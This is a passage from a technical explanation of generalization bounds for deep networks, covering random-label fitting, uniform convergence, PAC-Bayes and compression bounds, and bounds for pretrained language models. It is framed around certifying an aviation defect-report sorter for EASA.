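R = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here h(xᵢ) is the label, +1 or −1, that model h gives to input xᵢ, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by the flip of a coin. In words, replace the true labels with coin flips, find the model in the class that matches them best, and average the result over many rounds of flips. A class with one model scores 0, and a class that can fit any labels scores 1. The bound is

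true error ≤ observed error + R + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

so a score of 1 makes it vacuous.

To get a smaller score, theorists restrict the class to models with small weights. For a linear classifier, the gap is then of the order of ‖w‖ / (γ√n), where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of weights and γ, the *margin*, is the amount by which the score of the right label exceeds that of the best wrong one on the training data. The number of weights does not appear in this expression. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) shows when this helps, using the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximizes the margin. If engineers keep adding input features and the classifier generalizes equally well, the VC dimension cannot explain the result, because it grows with every feature, but a bound based on the margin may.

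For deep networks, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give two leading bounds of this type. One has the order

(B · L · √h) / (γ · √n) × ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ × dist

B is the maximum length of an input vector, L the number of layers, and h the number of units per layer. The spectral norm ‖Wₖ‖ is the largest factor by which layer k can stretch its input, and "dist" measures how far training moved the weights from their random starting values. The observed error in this bound includes every training case with a margin below γ. The product of the norms makes such bounds very large for deep networks. For example, 32 layers, each with a norm of 2, together contribute a factor of 4.3 billion.

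### Networks that fit random labels

Rademacher complexity measures how well a model class can fit random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this on standard image classifiers by replacing every training label with a random one, without changing the images, the architecture or the training settings. One network, a small version of Inception with 1.65 million parameters, was trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. It fitted the random labels perfectly and scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing gives. With the true labels and the same settings, it also fitted the training set perfectly but scored 85.75% on the test set.

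A bound that depends only on the architecture, the inputs and the number of examples has the same value for both runs. The gap with random labels was about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound has to be at least that large. Such a bound is useless for the true labels, where the gap was 14 points, and cannot explain why that gap was smaller.

The result also held on a larger data set, ImageNet, where a larger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks could also fit images made of random noise. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + k weights can fit any labels on n examples with k features each, so even modest networks have enough capacity to fit random labels.

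Engineers use regularization, such as penalties on large weights, to control capacity, but it usually had a limited effect in these experiments. The network that scored 85.75% had no weight penalty, and adding one along with randomly cropped training images raised the score only to 89.05%. The ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with regularization switched on. However, a network called AlexNet could no longer fit random CIFAR-10 labels once it had a weight penalty.

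Another reply is that training favors simple models, so the effective class is much smaller than the architecture allows. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the experiment counts against this too. If training could reach only a simple class, the gap would be small for any labels, and a network given random labels would have done badly on its training set, but the network fitted the random labels almost perfectly.

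### Uniform convergence and its limits

A bound that adapts to the trained network remained possible. Norms and margins differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels, so bounds based on them could in principle differ too. Nagarajan and Kolter tested how such bounds change with the amount of data. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until 99% of the training cases had a margin of at least 10. As the number of examples n grew, the test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times the data, the error fell by a factor of 2.7 and the bounds rose by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values with more data. The networks were trained on one example at a time, and this growth was less severe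 with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence can fail even for a linear classifier. In their example, a few input dimensions separate two classes perfectly and a much larger number contain only noise. Training finds the right direction in the informative dimensions, but it also adds the noise of every training example to the weights. This barely affects predictions on new cases, because their noise is unrelated, so the true error is at most a small ε.

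Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a data set that is exactly as probable as the original, but the model gets every example in it wrong. A uniform bound may exclude a fraction δ of possible data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for all models. The remaining data sets still include the reversed training sets of some models. Those models have an observed error of 100% on their reversed sets, although their true error is almost zero. Any uniform bound is therefore at least 1 − ε, even if the class contains only models that training returns, all of which have a low true error.

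They found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell steadily with more data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point, for training sets of up to about 60,000 points.

The pairs that make the bound uninformative have a high observed error and a low true error, whereas a safety engineer worries about the reverse. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover a purely one-sided bound. But they think the existing tools would be hard to make one-sided, and they show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

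Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the technique can still explain part of the result. They replace the trained model with a surrogate that depends less on the details of the training data. The surrogate fits the training data slightly worse, but it may belong to a class where uniform convergence works. The original model's expected gap is the sum of the difference in true error between the two models, the surrogate's gap, and the difference in their observed errors.

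In one example, the inputs are strings of bits. The model errs only on strings outside the training set that match a training example with every bit flipped. Uniform convergence fails for this model just as it did for the noisy classifier. The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training example and averages over all the values they could have had. For 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, discarding 20 bits from each limits the expected gap to about 1.4%.

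The calculation requires the distribution of the inputs, which an applicant never knows, so it can explain why a model generalizes but cannot be used to certify one. Negrea and colleagues also had to correct a second example, on linear regression, after Alexander Tsigler found a missing assumption. The corrected theorem needs the same conditions as earlier work by Bartlett and others, rather than the slightly weaker ones originally stated.

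### Testing whether the measures track generalization

A vacuous bound could still help an applicant choose between designs if it were larger for networks that generalize worse. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested about 40 measures of complexity on more than 10,000 image classifiers. Their main experiment used 2,187 networks, one for each combination of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three values per setting. They trained the networks to about the same loss, then used rank correlation to compare each measure's ranking with the ranking by actual generalization gap. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and −1 means a reversed order.

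| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 |
| Path norm | 0.373 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.484 |
| Actual gap with a little random noise added | 0.714 |

The path norm combines the weights along every route from input to output. Sharpness measures how much small changes to the weights can worsen the fit to the training data. The last row shows roughly the best any measure could do, given the noise. The VC dimension had the wrong sign because deeper networks had a larger dimension but usually a smaller gap.

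Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averages like these can hide complete failures. They compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting and asked whether each measure predicted which had the larger gap. After 1.6 million comparisons of 24 measures, they found that every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it was wrong from every random starting point. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but none reliably predicted the effect of width, partly because width changed the gap by more than the noise in only 328 of 4,000 comparisons.

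More recent work found problems even with the better measures. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 barely affected the test error, but it raised the path norm from about 0.1 to more than 100,000 and changed how the norm varied with the amount of data. A leading PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although their test errors differed widely.

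Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. It was not vacuous, and it ranked the three data sets correctly. However, it hardly depends on how the network was trained, so it cannot show whether one training method is better than another. This is a serious limitation for the sorter, because fine-tuning is the only part the organization controls.

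### Why no measure is tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for large model classes, no formula that uses only the training set, the trained model and the hypothesis class can be close to the true error in all situations. The poor results may therefore not simply mean that nobody has found the right formula yet.

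The reason is easiest to see with d equally likely cases that the class can shatter. A training set of n examples leaves at least d − n of them unseen. Suppose the trained model fits every example. It may also be right about every unseen case, which makes its true error zero. But if the unseen labels are coin flips, its true error is about (d − n)/(2d) or more. The training set and the model can be identical in both situations, so any formula has to give the same estimate for both. The best estimate is halfway between, which is off by (d − n)/(4d) each time. When n is half of d, that is 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points. With a VC dimension of 7 billion, the error is at least that large for every training set of up to 3.5 billion examples, including any that the maintenance organization could collect. The theorem applies to about half of all combinations of training procedure and distribution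 in this setting, not just a few contrived ones.

A formula could also use a full description of the training procedure. Gastpar and colleagues proved that this helps only to a degree, because a procedure that learns some kinds of problem well cannot have a bound that is tight for all distributions. In one example with 11 possible labels, any estimate of the true error is off by about 45 percentage points with more than 40% probability.

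They acknowledge that researchers can reasonably disagree about what this means for practice. An applicant needs a bound that is tight for one model and one stream of reports, which the theorems allow. But the theorems imply that a bound from training data can be reliably tight only with an explicit assumption about the distribution or the training procedure. A test set avoids the problem because it supplies labels that the model did not train on.

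### Borrowing a bound from a simpler model

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, still list VC and norm-based bounds as vacuous for deep networks. They propose a practical version of the surrogate idea. An applicant trains a second, simpler model that has a good bound of its own, from PAC-Bayes or compression methods, and then measures how often the two models disagree on new cases. If both outputs are labels, then

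true error of the large model ≤ true error of the simple model + rate of disagreement

The disagreement rate does not depend on the true labels, so we can estimate it from unlabeled cases. The size of the large model does not enter the calculation. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to several networks, including the language model GPT-2 on product reviews, without changing the networks or how they were trained. The resulting bounds were much tighter than the other computable bounds for unmodified networks.

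The maintenance organization has plenty of unlabeled reports, so it could use this method for the sorter. Suppose the simple model has a proved error limit of 3%, and the two models disagree on 100 of 10,000 new reports. The exact 95% limit on disagreement is 1.18%, so the sorter's true error is at most 4.2%, with 90% confidence because each limit may fail 5% of the time. But this limit is for the error over all reports. If only one report in fifty is urgent, all the disagreements could fall on urgent ones, and the limit on disagreement among those would be 59%. To get a useful limit on missed urgent reports, the organization would have to label the new reports, because it needs to know which ones are urgent.

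## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The union bound is vacuous for the sorter because it splits δ equally among 2^112,000,000,000 settings of the weights, nearly all of which training would never return. Compression bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds let an applicant give larger shares to the models that training is more likely to return, as long as the shares add up to at most δ and the applicant chooses them before seeing the training data. These bounds account for most of the non-vacuous limits that researchers have calculated from training data for networks with millions of parameters.

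### The Occam bound

A code is a convenient way to choose the shares. Suppose the applicant decides in advance how to write models as strings of bits, and no string is the beginning of another, so it is always clear where each one ends. A model whose string has b bits gets the share δ · 2^(−b). Someone who generated bits by tossing a fair coin would produce that string with probability 2^(−b). These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the shares cannot add up to more than δ. Using each model's share in place of δ in Hoeffding's inequality gives the *Occam bound*:

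true error ≤ observed error + √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The name refers to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. The bound holds for all models at once, so it applies however training searches among them. If every string has the same length, the bound is the ordinary union bound.

Suppose again that the organization trains on 100,000 urgent reports. Writing down all the weights takes 112 billion bits, which gives the earlier margin of 62,000 percentage points. For a margin of 10 points, the description has to fit in about 2,880 bits, or 360 bytes, which is roughly three sentences of English. This is more feasible than it sounds, because the bits only have to describe what the organization learned from its reports. The decoder, the program that turns the bits back into a model, can be any size and can even contain the pretrained model, as long as it does not depend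 on the training reports.

The Occam bound also suits the order of EASA's objectives. An applicant who commits to a code, a maximum length and a number of reports knows the margin before training starts, when LM-04 calls for a bound. The calculation does not use the test set, so checking the result against the test set under LM-14 adds evidence.

As with test sets, Hoeffding's margin is too wide when errors are rare. A tighter version is

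kl(observed error, true error) ≤ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

where kl(q, p) is the measure of how far an observed error q lies from a true error p in the derivation of Hoeffding's inequality. The limit is the largest true error that satisfies the inequality. With 2,880 bits and no errors on the 100,000 training reports, it is 2.0%, compared with 10% from the simpler formula.

### From one model to a distribution

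Specifying one exact model can waste bits. Suppose each of 1,024 models is encoded in 10 bits, and 64 of them fit the data equally well. If the applicant can use any of the 64, then 6 of the 10 bits only distinguish among those 64 and carry no information about the data. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this waste because they apply to a distribution over models instead of a single model.

The *prior*, P, is a distribution over models that the applicant fixes before seeing the data. The *posterior*, Q, is the distribution that training produces. Despite these names, the prior need not be anyone's belief, and the posterior need not follow from Bayes' rule. The penalty is the *KL divergence* between them:

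KL(Q‖P) = average, over models h drawn from Q, of ln( Q(h) / P(h) )

The KL divergence is zero if training leaves the distribution unchanged, and it grows as Q concentrates on models that had little probability under P. If P is uniform over the 1,024 models and Q is uniform over the 64 good ones, the divergence is ln(1,024/64) = ln 16, or 4 bits instead of 10.

David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes theorems in the late 1990s. One version appears in Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

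true error of Q ≤ observed error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

The error of Q is the average error of a model drawn from Q, with a new draw for each prediction. If Q puts all its probability on one model h, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which equals b ln 2 when P(h) is 2^(−b). The result is the Occam bound with slightly larger constants, so counting bits is a special case of PAC-Bayes.

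John Langford and Matthias Seeger tightened the theorem by using kl:

kl(observed error of Q, true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

Another form, due to Olivier Catoni, gives the limit without having to solve an inequality. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a version that holds for every positive number λ at once:

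true error of Q ≤ [ 1 − exp( −( λ · observed error of Q + KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) ) / n ) ] / ( 1 − e^(−λ/n) )

The applicant tries different values of λ and keeps the smallest bound. Lamb and colleagues point out that this gives the same bound as the kl form with the same logarithmic term. Earlier Catoni bounds held only for a λ chosen in advance, so searching for the best value required an additional union bound.

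### Calculating a bound

The calculation has six steps:

1. Fix the prior, or the code, without looking at the data that will enter the bound.
2. Train the network.
3. Simplify it, either by compressing it or by adding random noise to its weights.
4. Measure the simplified network's error on the training data. For a noisy network, average over many random draws and allow for the uncertainty of that average.
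5. Count the bits or calculate the KL divergence, including every choice made after seeing the data. Recording which of K settings gave the best result takes about log₂ K bits.
6. Put both numbers into one of the formulas.

The simplification in step 3 largely determines the result. One common method is pruning, which sets most weights to zero. Another is training in a *random subspace*, as Lotfi and colleagues do. They write the network's D weights as θ = θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed random matrix (not the prior here), and w is a list of only d numbers. Training changes only w. The matrix can be regenerated from a short seed, so the description has to contain only w.

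The next step is quantization, which rounds the numbers in w to a few shared values. Lotfi and colleagues learn these values during training and give common ones shorter codes. With L values, an average of H bits per number and 16 bits to store each value, the description takes at most about dH + L(16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits. If the organization described its fine-tuning with 1,000 numbers, eight shared values and an average of 2 bits per number, the total would be 2,210 bits, plus about 22 to mark where the description ends. On 100,000 urgent reports, the Occam margin would be 8.8 points. If the sorter missed 2% of those reports, the kl version would limit its true error to 5.5%. Using fewer numbers or coarser rounding would shorten the description but probably increase the sorter's training errors.

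Adding noise to the weights achieves something similar without a code. If predictions barely change when a weight moves, that weight doesn't need to be specified precisely. Suppose the prior for a weight is Gaussian. The weight adds nothing to the KL divergence if the noisy trained weight has the same center and spread as the prior, but adds about 3.3 bits if the center is the same and the spread has to be 16 times smaller.

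### Learning the prior from data

The prior has to be independent only of the data that enter the bound. An applicant can therefore split the training data, train a network on part A, center the prior on that network, and continue training on part B. The observed error and n in the formula must come from part B alone. A larger part A usually gives a better prior, but it leaves fewer cases for the bound. On CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues reduced their limit on the error from 58.2% to 16.6% by learning the prior this way.

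The prior can also come from a different data set. When Lotfi and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, their error bound for CIFAR-10 fell from 58.2% to 35.1%, even though they still used all the CIFAR-10 training data to compute it. The sorter's case is similar because its pretraining comes before the organization's own reports. The bound covers only what happens after the prior is fixed, so it doesn't explain why the pretrained network was a good starting point.

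### Results on image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with many more parameters than training examples. They trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 55,000 MNIST images, with the task simplified to telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then gave each weight its own amount of Gaussian noise and adjusted the weights and noise together for 200,000 steps to minimize the bound. They centered the prior on the random initial weights.

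The bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while the noisy networks had test errors of 3.2% to 3.5%. The network with the lowest bound had 471,000 parameters and a KL divergence of 5,144, which is equivalent to about 930 bytes. Its noisy version had a training error of 2.8%, for which McAllester's formula gives a bound of about 24.5%, well above the 16.1% from the kl form.

Dziugaite and Roy also trained the same architecture on random labels. The KL divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous, as it should. Unlike a penalty based only on the architecture, the KL divergence depends on how far training had to move the weights and how precisely it had to set them, so it can be larger for random labels than for true ones.

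EASA suggests compression as a way to get stronger bounds and cites *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018). Trained networks tend to be stable under noise, so a disturbance added at one layer mostly dies out in later layers. The paper's method uses this stability to replace the network with one that has far fewer effective parameters and nearly the same outputs. According to the survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), the two networks' scores for each category may differ by at most a set margin. The survey also notes that a "helper string", such as a list of random numbers, can tighten the bound. Because the designer fixes this string before training, it does not count toward the length of the compressed network's description.

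*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) reports that the bounds of Arora and colleagues were orders of magnitude smaller than earlier ones, but still vacuous on both MNIST and ImageNet. An applicant who relied only on the Arora paper, which is the one EASA cites, would therefore be unlikely to get a usable bound.

Zhou and colleagues used ordinary compression software instead. For MNIST, they took a network with 431,000 parameters, removed all but 1.5% of its weights, and stored each remaining weight as one of 16 shared values. Adjusting for the noise the network could tolerate gave an effective size of 6.23 KiB, and the error bound was 46%. For ImageNet, they compressed a network from 5.93 MiB to an effective 350 KiB and obtained a bound of 96.5%. Random guessing among 1,000 categories is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound was non-vacuous.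 It was the first such bound at that scale, but it was far too weak for an applicant to use. They estimated that an effective size of 30 KiB would give a sharp bound. At that size, the kl formula would give about 33% for a network with 10% training error and 30% test error.

In 2021 María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues combined learned priors with training that directly minimized a PAC-Bayes bound. Lotfi and colleagues list the resulting bound on MNIST error as 1.5%. A later comparison in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists about 2.3% for a fully connected network, so the two figures may refer to different network designs.

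Lotfi and colleagues then used random subspaces and learned quantization to shrink an MNIST network to 0.38 KB, about 6% of the size Zhou and colleagues had reached. The table gives the main bounds at 95% confidence or slightly higher.

| Work | Data set | Prior fixed without these data | Prior learned from part of the data | Network covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | 16.1% | – | Noisy |
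| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST | 46% | – | Compressed and noisy |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 96.5% | – | Compressed and noisy |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST | 21.7% | 1.5% | Noisy |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 16.7% | Noisy |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% | Compressed |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | Compressed |
| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% | Compressed |

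On ImageNet, compression left the network fitting its training data poorly. Lotfi and colleagues reduced the network to 46.3 KB, but their upper bound on its error with a fixed prior was still 93.5% (94.1% in the text of the paper). The kl formula implies that a network of that size with that bound must have misclassified roughly 70% of its training images. Its size would have allowed a much lower bound if it had fitted those images well.

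### Certifying the deployed network

All the limits in the table apply to a compressed or noisy network, but an applicant usually wants to deploy the original. The simplest answer is to deploy the compressed network. This fits EASA's process. If pruning or quantization changes a model's behavior, EASA wants developers to deal with that during training and validation, before they verify the model on the test set. But the compressed network may be much less accurate than the original.

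Deploying a noisy network is harder to justify. It draws new weights for each prediction, so it could label the same defect report urgent one day and routine the next. Noise can also make a network much less accurate. In one experiment by Göring and colleagues, adding noise to an image network's weights reduced its accuracy to 67%. A simple classifier that used the noisy network's internal features, but not the network's final layer, still reached 84%. This suggests that noise-based bounds are often loose because the final layer is fragile, even when the network has learned useful features.

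The disagreement method of Bazinet and colleagues leaves the deployed network unchanged and bounds its error using a bound on a simpler surrogate. The next table gives their bounds, at 99% confidence, for an MNIST network with a test error of 0.50% and a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.84%.

| How they obtained the limit | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
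| Compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate from Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Bound from a partition of the inputs, no surrogate | 86.55% | 90.58% |

Pick-To-Learn uses *sample compression*, which counts training examples instead of bits. If an applicant can rebuild the model from k of the n training examples, the other n − k serve as test cases. The penalty reflects the number of ways to choose the k examples. For example, identifying 1,000 reports out of 100,000 takes about 8,070 bits, which corresponds to a margin of 17 points. This penalty disappears if the applicant picks the examples at random before training, because the rest are then an ordinary test set. The best surrogate in the table chose its examples this way, so the tightest result relies on a test-set bound.

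Disagreement can also make a good surrogate less useful. The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 had an error bound of 20.15%, but its disagreement with the deployed network added about 15 points to the network's bound. Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge that finding a surrogate for a very complex model can be difficult. Their method can also bound the difference in true error between a model and its quantized version, without a certified surrogate. An applicant could use this bound as evidence when EASA asks whether converting the model for the operational hardware has harmed it.

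Khoat Than and Dat Phan proposed the partition bound in 2025 as a non-vacuous guarantee that applies to the trained model itself, without changes or a surrogate. It divides the possible inputs into regions. In tests by Bazinet and colleagues, however, it gave an error bound of 90.58% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. It gave a similar value on MNIST, although MNIST is much easier.

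In October 2026 Göring and colleagues reported limits for unmodified networks at 95% confidence. For a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 4.3%, their limit was 12.4%, lower than any CIFAR-10 limit in the table. Their 2.6% on MNIST is higher than the 1.79% from a random subset. They divide the training data into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one of the parts. On the missing part, they measure how often a case's nearest neighbors in the network's last hidden layer predict the wrong label, and how often this prediction differs from the network's own. They then use unlabeled data to measure how often the extra network disagrees with the deployed one. The limit is the sum of these three rates, which were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2% for the CIFAR-10 network, plus an allowance for sampling error.

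This too is mainly a held-out test. The held-out part has labels, so an applicant could measure the extra network's error on it directly and add only the disagreement with the deployed network. That would usually give a smaller limit, because the extra network can be wrong only where the neighbor prediction is wrong or the two differ, so its error rate is at most the sum of those two rates. The neighbor step is more useful for diagnosis. For example, it can show whether a network has learned poor features or uses good features badly.

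### Comparison with a test set

A test set usually gives a tighter bound than any of these methods. Dziugaite and Roy reported about 3% from held-out images, compared with PAC-Bayes bounds of 16% to 22%. Learned priors seem to close the gap, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that they do so by turning the calculation into a test-set bound. If the model learns nearly everything from part A, the KL divergence is close to zero, and the bound mostly reflects the error on part B. In their experiments, a simple Hoeffding bound on part B, with no further training, was competitive with published bounds that used learned priors, and sometimes better.

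The surrogates of Bazinet and colleagues show the same pattern. They trained the MNIST surrogate on 20% of the training set and the CIFAR-10 surrogate on 60% or 70% before calculating the PAC-Bayes bounds. The later training added an average KL divergence of 4.68 for MNIST and 1.62 for CIFAR-10, less than 7 bits in either case. The compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate improved little, if at all, after its initial training.

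One defense of training-data bounds is that they leave every labeled case available for training. Lamb and colleagues make this argument for safety applications, where labels are scarce. But a model must be very simple for such a bound to be as tight as one from held-out tests. Suppose the organization has only 5,000 urgent reports, trains on 4,000 and tests on 1,000, and the sorter misses 5 of the test reports. The exact 95% limit on its true error is 1.05%. If it instead trains on all 5,000 and the sorter misses 0.5% of them, the kl version of the Occam bound matches that limit only if the model's description fits in 8 bits, enough to distinguish 256 models. With 80 bits, a length that Lamb and colleagues reach for one adapted language model, the limit is 2.4%. Training on the extra 1,000 reports may make the sorter more accurate, but the improvement would have to be large to make up for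 the looser limit.

The other defense is that training-data bounds can help explain why learning works, whereas a test set only shows that a network is accurate. Lotfi and colleagues used their bounds to study why. Convolutional networks, which are designed to find local patterns in images, compressed better on CIFAR-10 and had better bounds than fully connected networks with the same number of parameters. This advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the pixels. When they shuffled the labels, the bounds rose to 100%, because any network that fitted the data took more bits to describe than the data themselves.

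They also tested the common idea that networks generalize because they train on small random batches. Training on the full data set at each step gave almost the same limits: 11.2% instead of 11.55% on MNIST, and 75.3% instead of 74.7% for one network on CIFAR-10. This suggests that random batches are not essential for generalization.

Compression only partly explains why networks generalize. Lotfi and colleagues found that their bounds were tighter for smaller networks, although larger ones often generalize better in practice. Also, a short description is enough to prove that a network will generalize, but a network with no known short description may generalize just as well.

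## Compression bounds for pretrained language models

Text creates two problems for the compression bounds that work on images. First, the Occam bound needs a loss with an upper limit, and the usual loss for a language model, the log-loss of the next token, has none. A small change to the model's predictions solves this. Second, it is unclear what to count as a case. There are far more tokens than documents, but each token depends on the ones before it, whereas documents are roughly independent. This problem has no such clean solution, and the tightest bounds get their large samples by covering less than an applicant might expect.

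### Putting a limit on log-loss

A model that gives the actual next token a probability of one in a trillion has a log-loss of about 40 bits on that token, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A few such tokens could outweigh millions of good predictions, and a sample might contain none of them. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with this through *prediction smoothing*, which mixes each prediction with a uniform guess:

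smoothed probability = (1 − α) · model's probability + α / V

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and α is the weight of the uniform guess. Smoothing gives every token a probability of at least α/V, so the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α). GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. With α = 10%, its loss on any token is at most 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to any prediction's loss. All losses lie in an interval of width Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α), or 18.8 bits here, and the Occam margin must be multiplied by Δ. A larger α narrows the interval but makes the predictions worse. The researchers therefore try several values and count the few bits needed to specify the chosen one as part of the model's compressed size.

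Uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of log₂(50,257), or about 15.6 bits per token, so a bound of 15.6 bits or more is vacuous. A bound below that holds only for the smoothed model, since the original may still have an enormous loss on some tokens. Smoothing never changes which token has the highest probability, so a bound on how often the model's top guess is wrong applies to the original model too.

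### Documents as samples

Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as one case and defined its loss as the average log-loss of its tokens. Their data set, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents. The smallest GPT-2 model has 124 million parameters, or about 15 per document. At 16 bits per parameter, the Occam margin would be about 174 bits per token, more than ten times the loss of uniform guessing.

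Their compression method, SubLoRA, combines two ways of training fewer numbers. The first is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which engineers normally use for fine-tuning. It freezes a matrix of weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights and thin matrices of rank 4, training adjusts 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. The second is the random subspace from the group's earlier work on images, applied here to the LoRA numbers:

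θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw)

The starting weights θ₀ are random, so everything the model learns about language is in the short list w. As in the image work, the method rounds the entries of w to a few shared values, here 11 or 17, and the description contains little besides these rounded entries. A list of 50,000 numbers with 11 possible values takes at most about 22 kilobytes and gives a margin of about 1.6 bits per token on 8 million documents.

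Measuring the loss on every training document would have taken three days on eight graphics processors. The researchers instead measured it on 10,000 documents drawn at random from the training set, which took 45 minutes on one processor. Hoeffding's inequality covers the error from this sampling too, adding about 0.2 bits to the bound when α = 10% and δ = 5%.

The table shows the results for the 124-million-parameter model. Top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's first guess is wrong.

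| Training method | Limit on log-loss, bits per token | Measured log-loss on validation text | Limit on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.41% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 | 96.52% |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | – | 99.99% |

The 12.12-bit bound was the first non-vacuous one for pretraining a large language model, but it applies to a very poor model. Compression raised the validation loss from 4.35 to 10.53 bits, and the samples Lotfi and colleagues printed are mostly ungrammatical strings of common words. The model did learn something from word order. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds became looser and the one on top-1 error became vacuous.

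The researchers also reported that larger models had better bounds. Four models with 354 to 849 million parameters had log-loss bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, compared with 12.12 bits for the smallest model. The improvement was at most 0.17 bits and did not grow steadily with size. All four did slightly worse than the smallest model on top-100 error, which counts an error only when the correct token is not among the model's 100 highest-ranked predictions. The researchers had tuned the smallest model far more thoroughly, so the larger ones could probably do better. These results are stronger evidence that increasing model size did not worsen the bounds than that it improved them.

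### Tokens as samples

OpenWebText has more than a thousand tokens per document. If each token counted as a case, the margin for the same description would be about 34 times smaller. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to count tokens without assuming they are independent.

Imagine a fixed model reading the text in order. Before each token, calculate the model's expected loss over all the tokens that could come next, weighted by how likely each one really is. Then reveal the actual token and subtract its loss from the expected loss. The difference can be positive or negative, but its average is zero whatever came before, like the winnings from a fair bet. A running total of fair bets is a *martingale*. Azuma's inequality, from 1967, limits how far such a total can drift from zero, and it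 gives the same formula that Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent cases. The last step is to divide δ among all the models that the code can describe, as in the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average expected loss, given each context ≤ observed loss + Δ · √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

Here m is the number of tokens, b is the length of the model's description in bits, and a *context* is the text that precedes a token in its document. Nobody can calculate the left side, because it depends on the true probabilities of the next token, but we can measure everything on the right.

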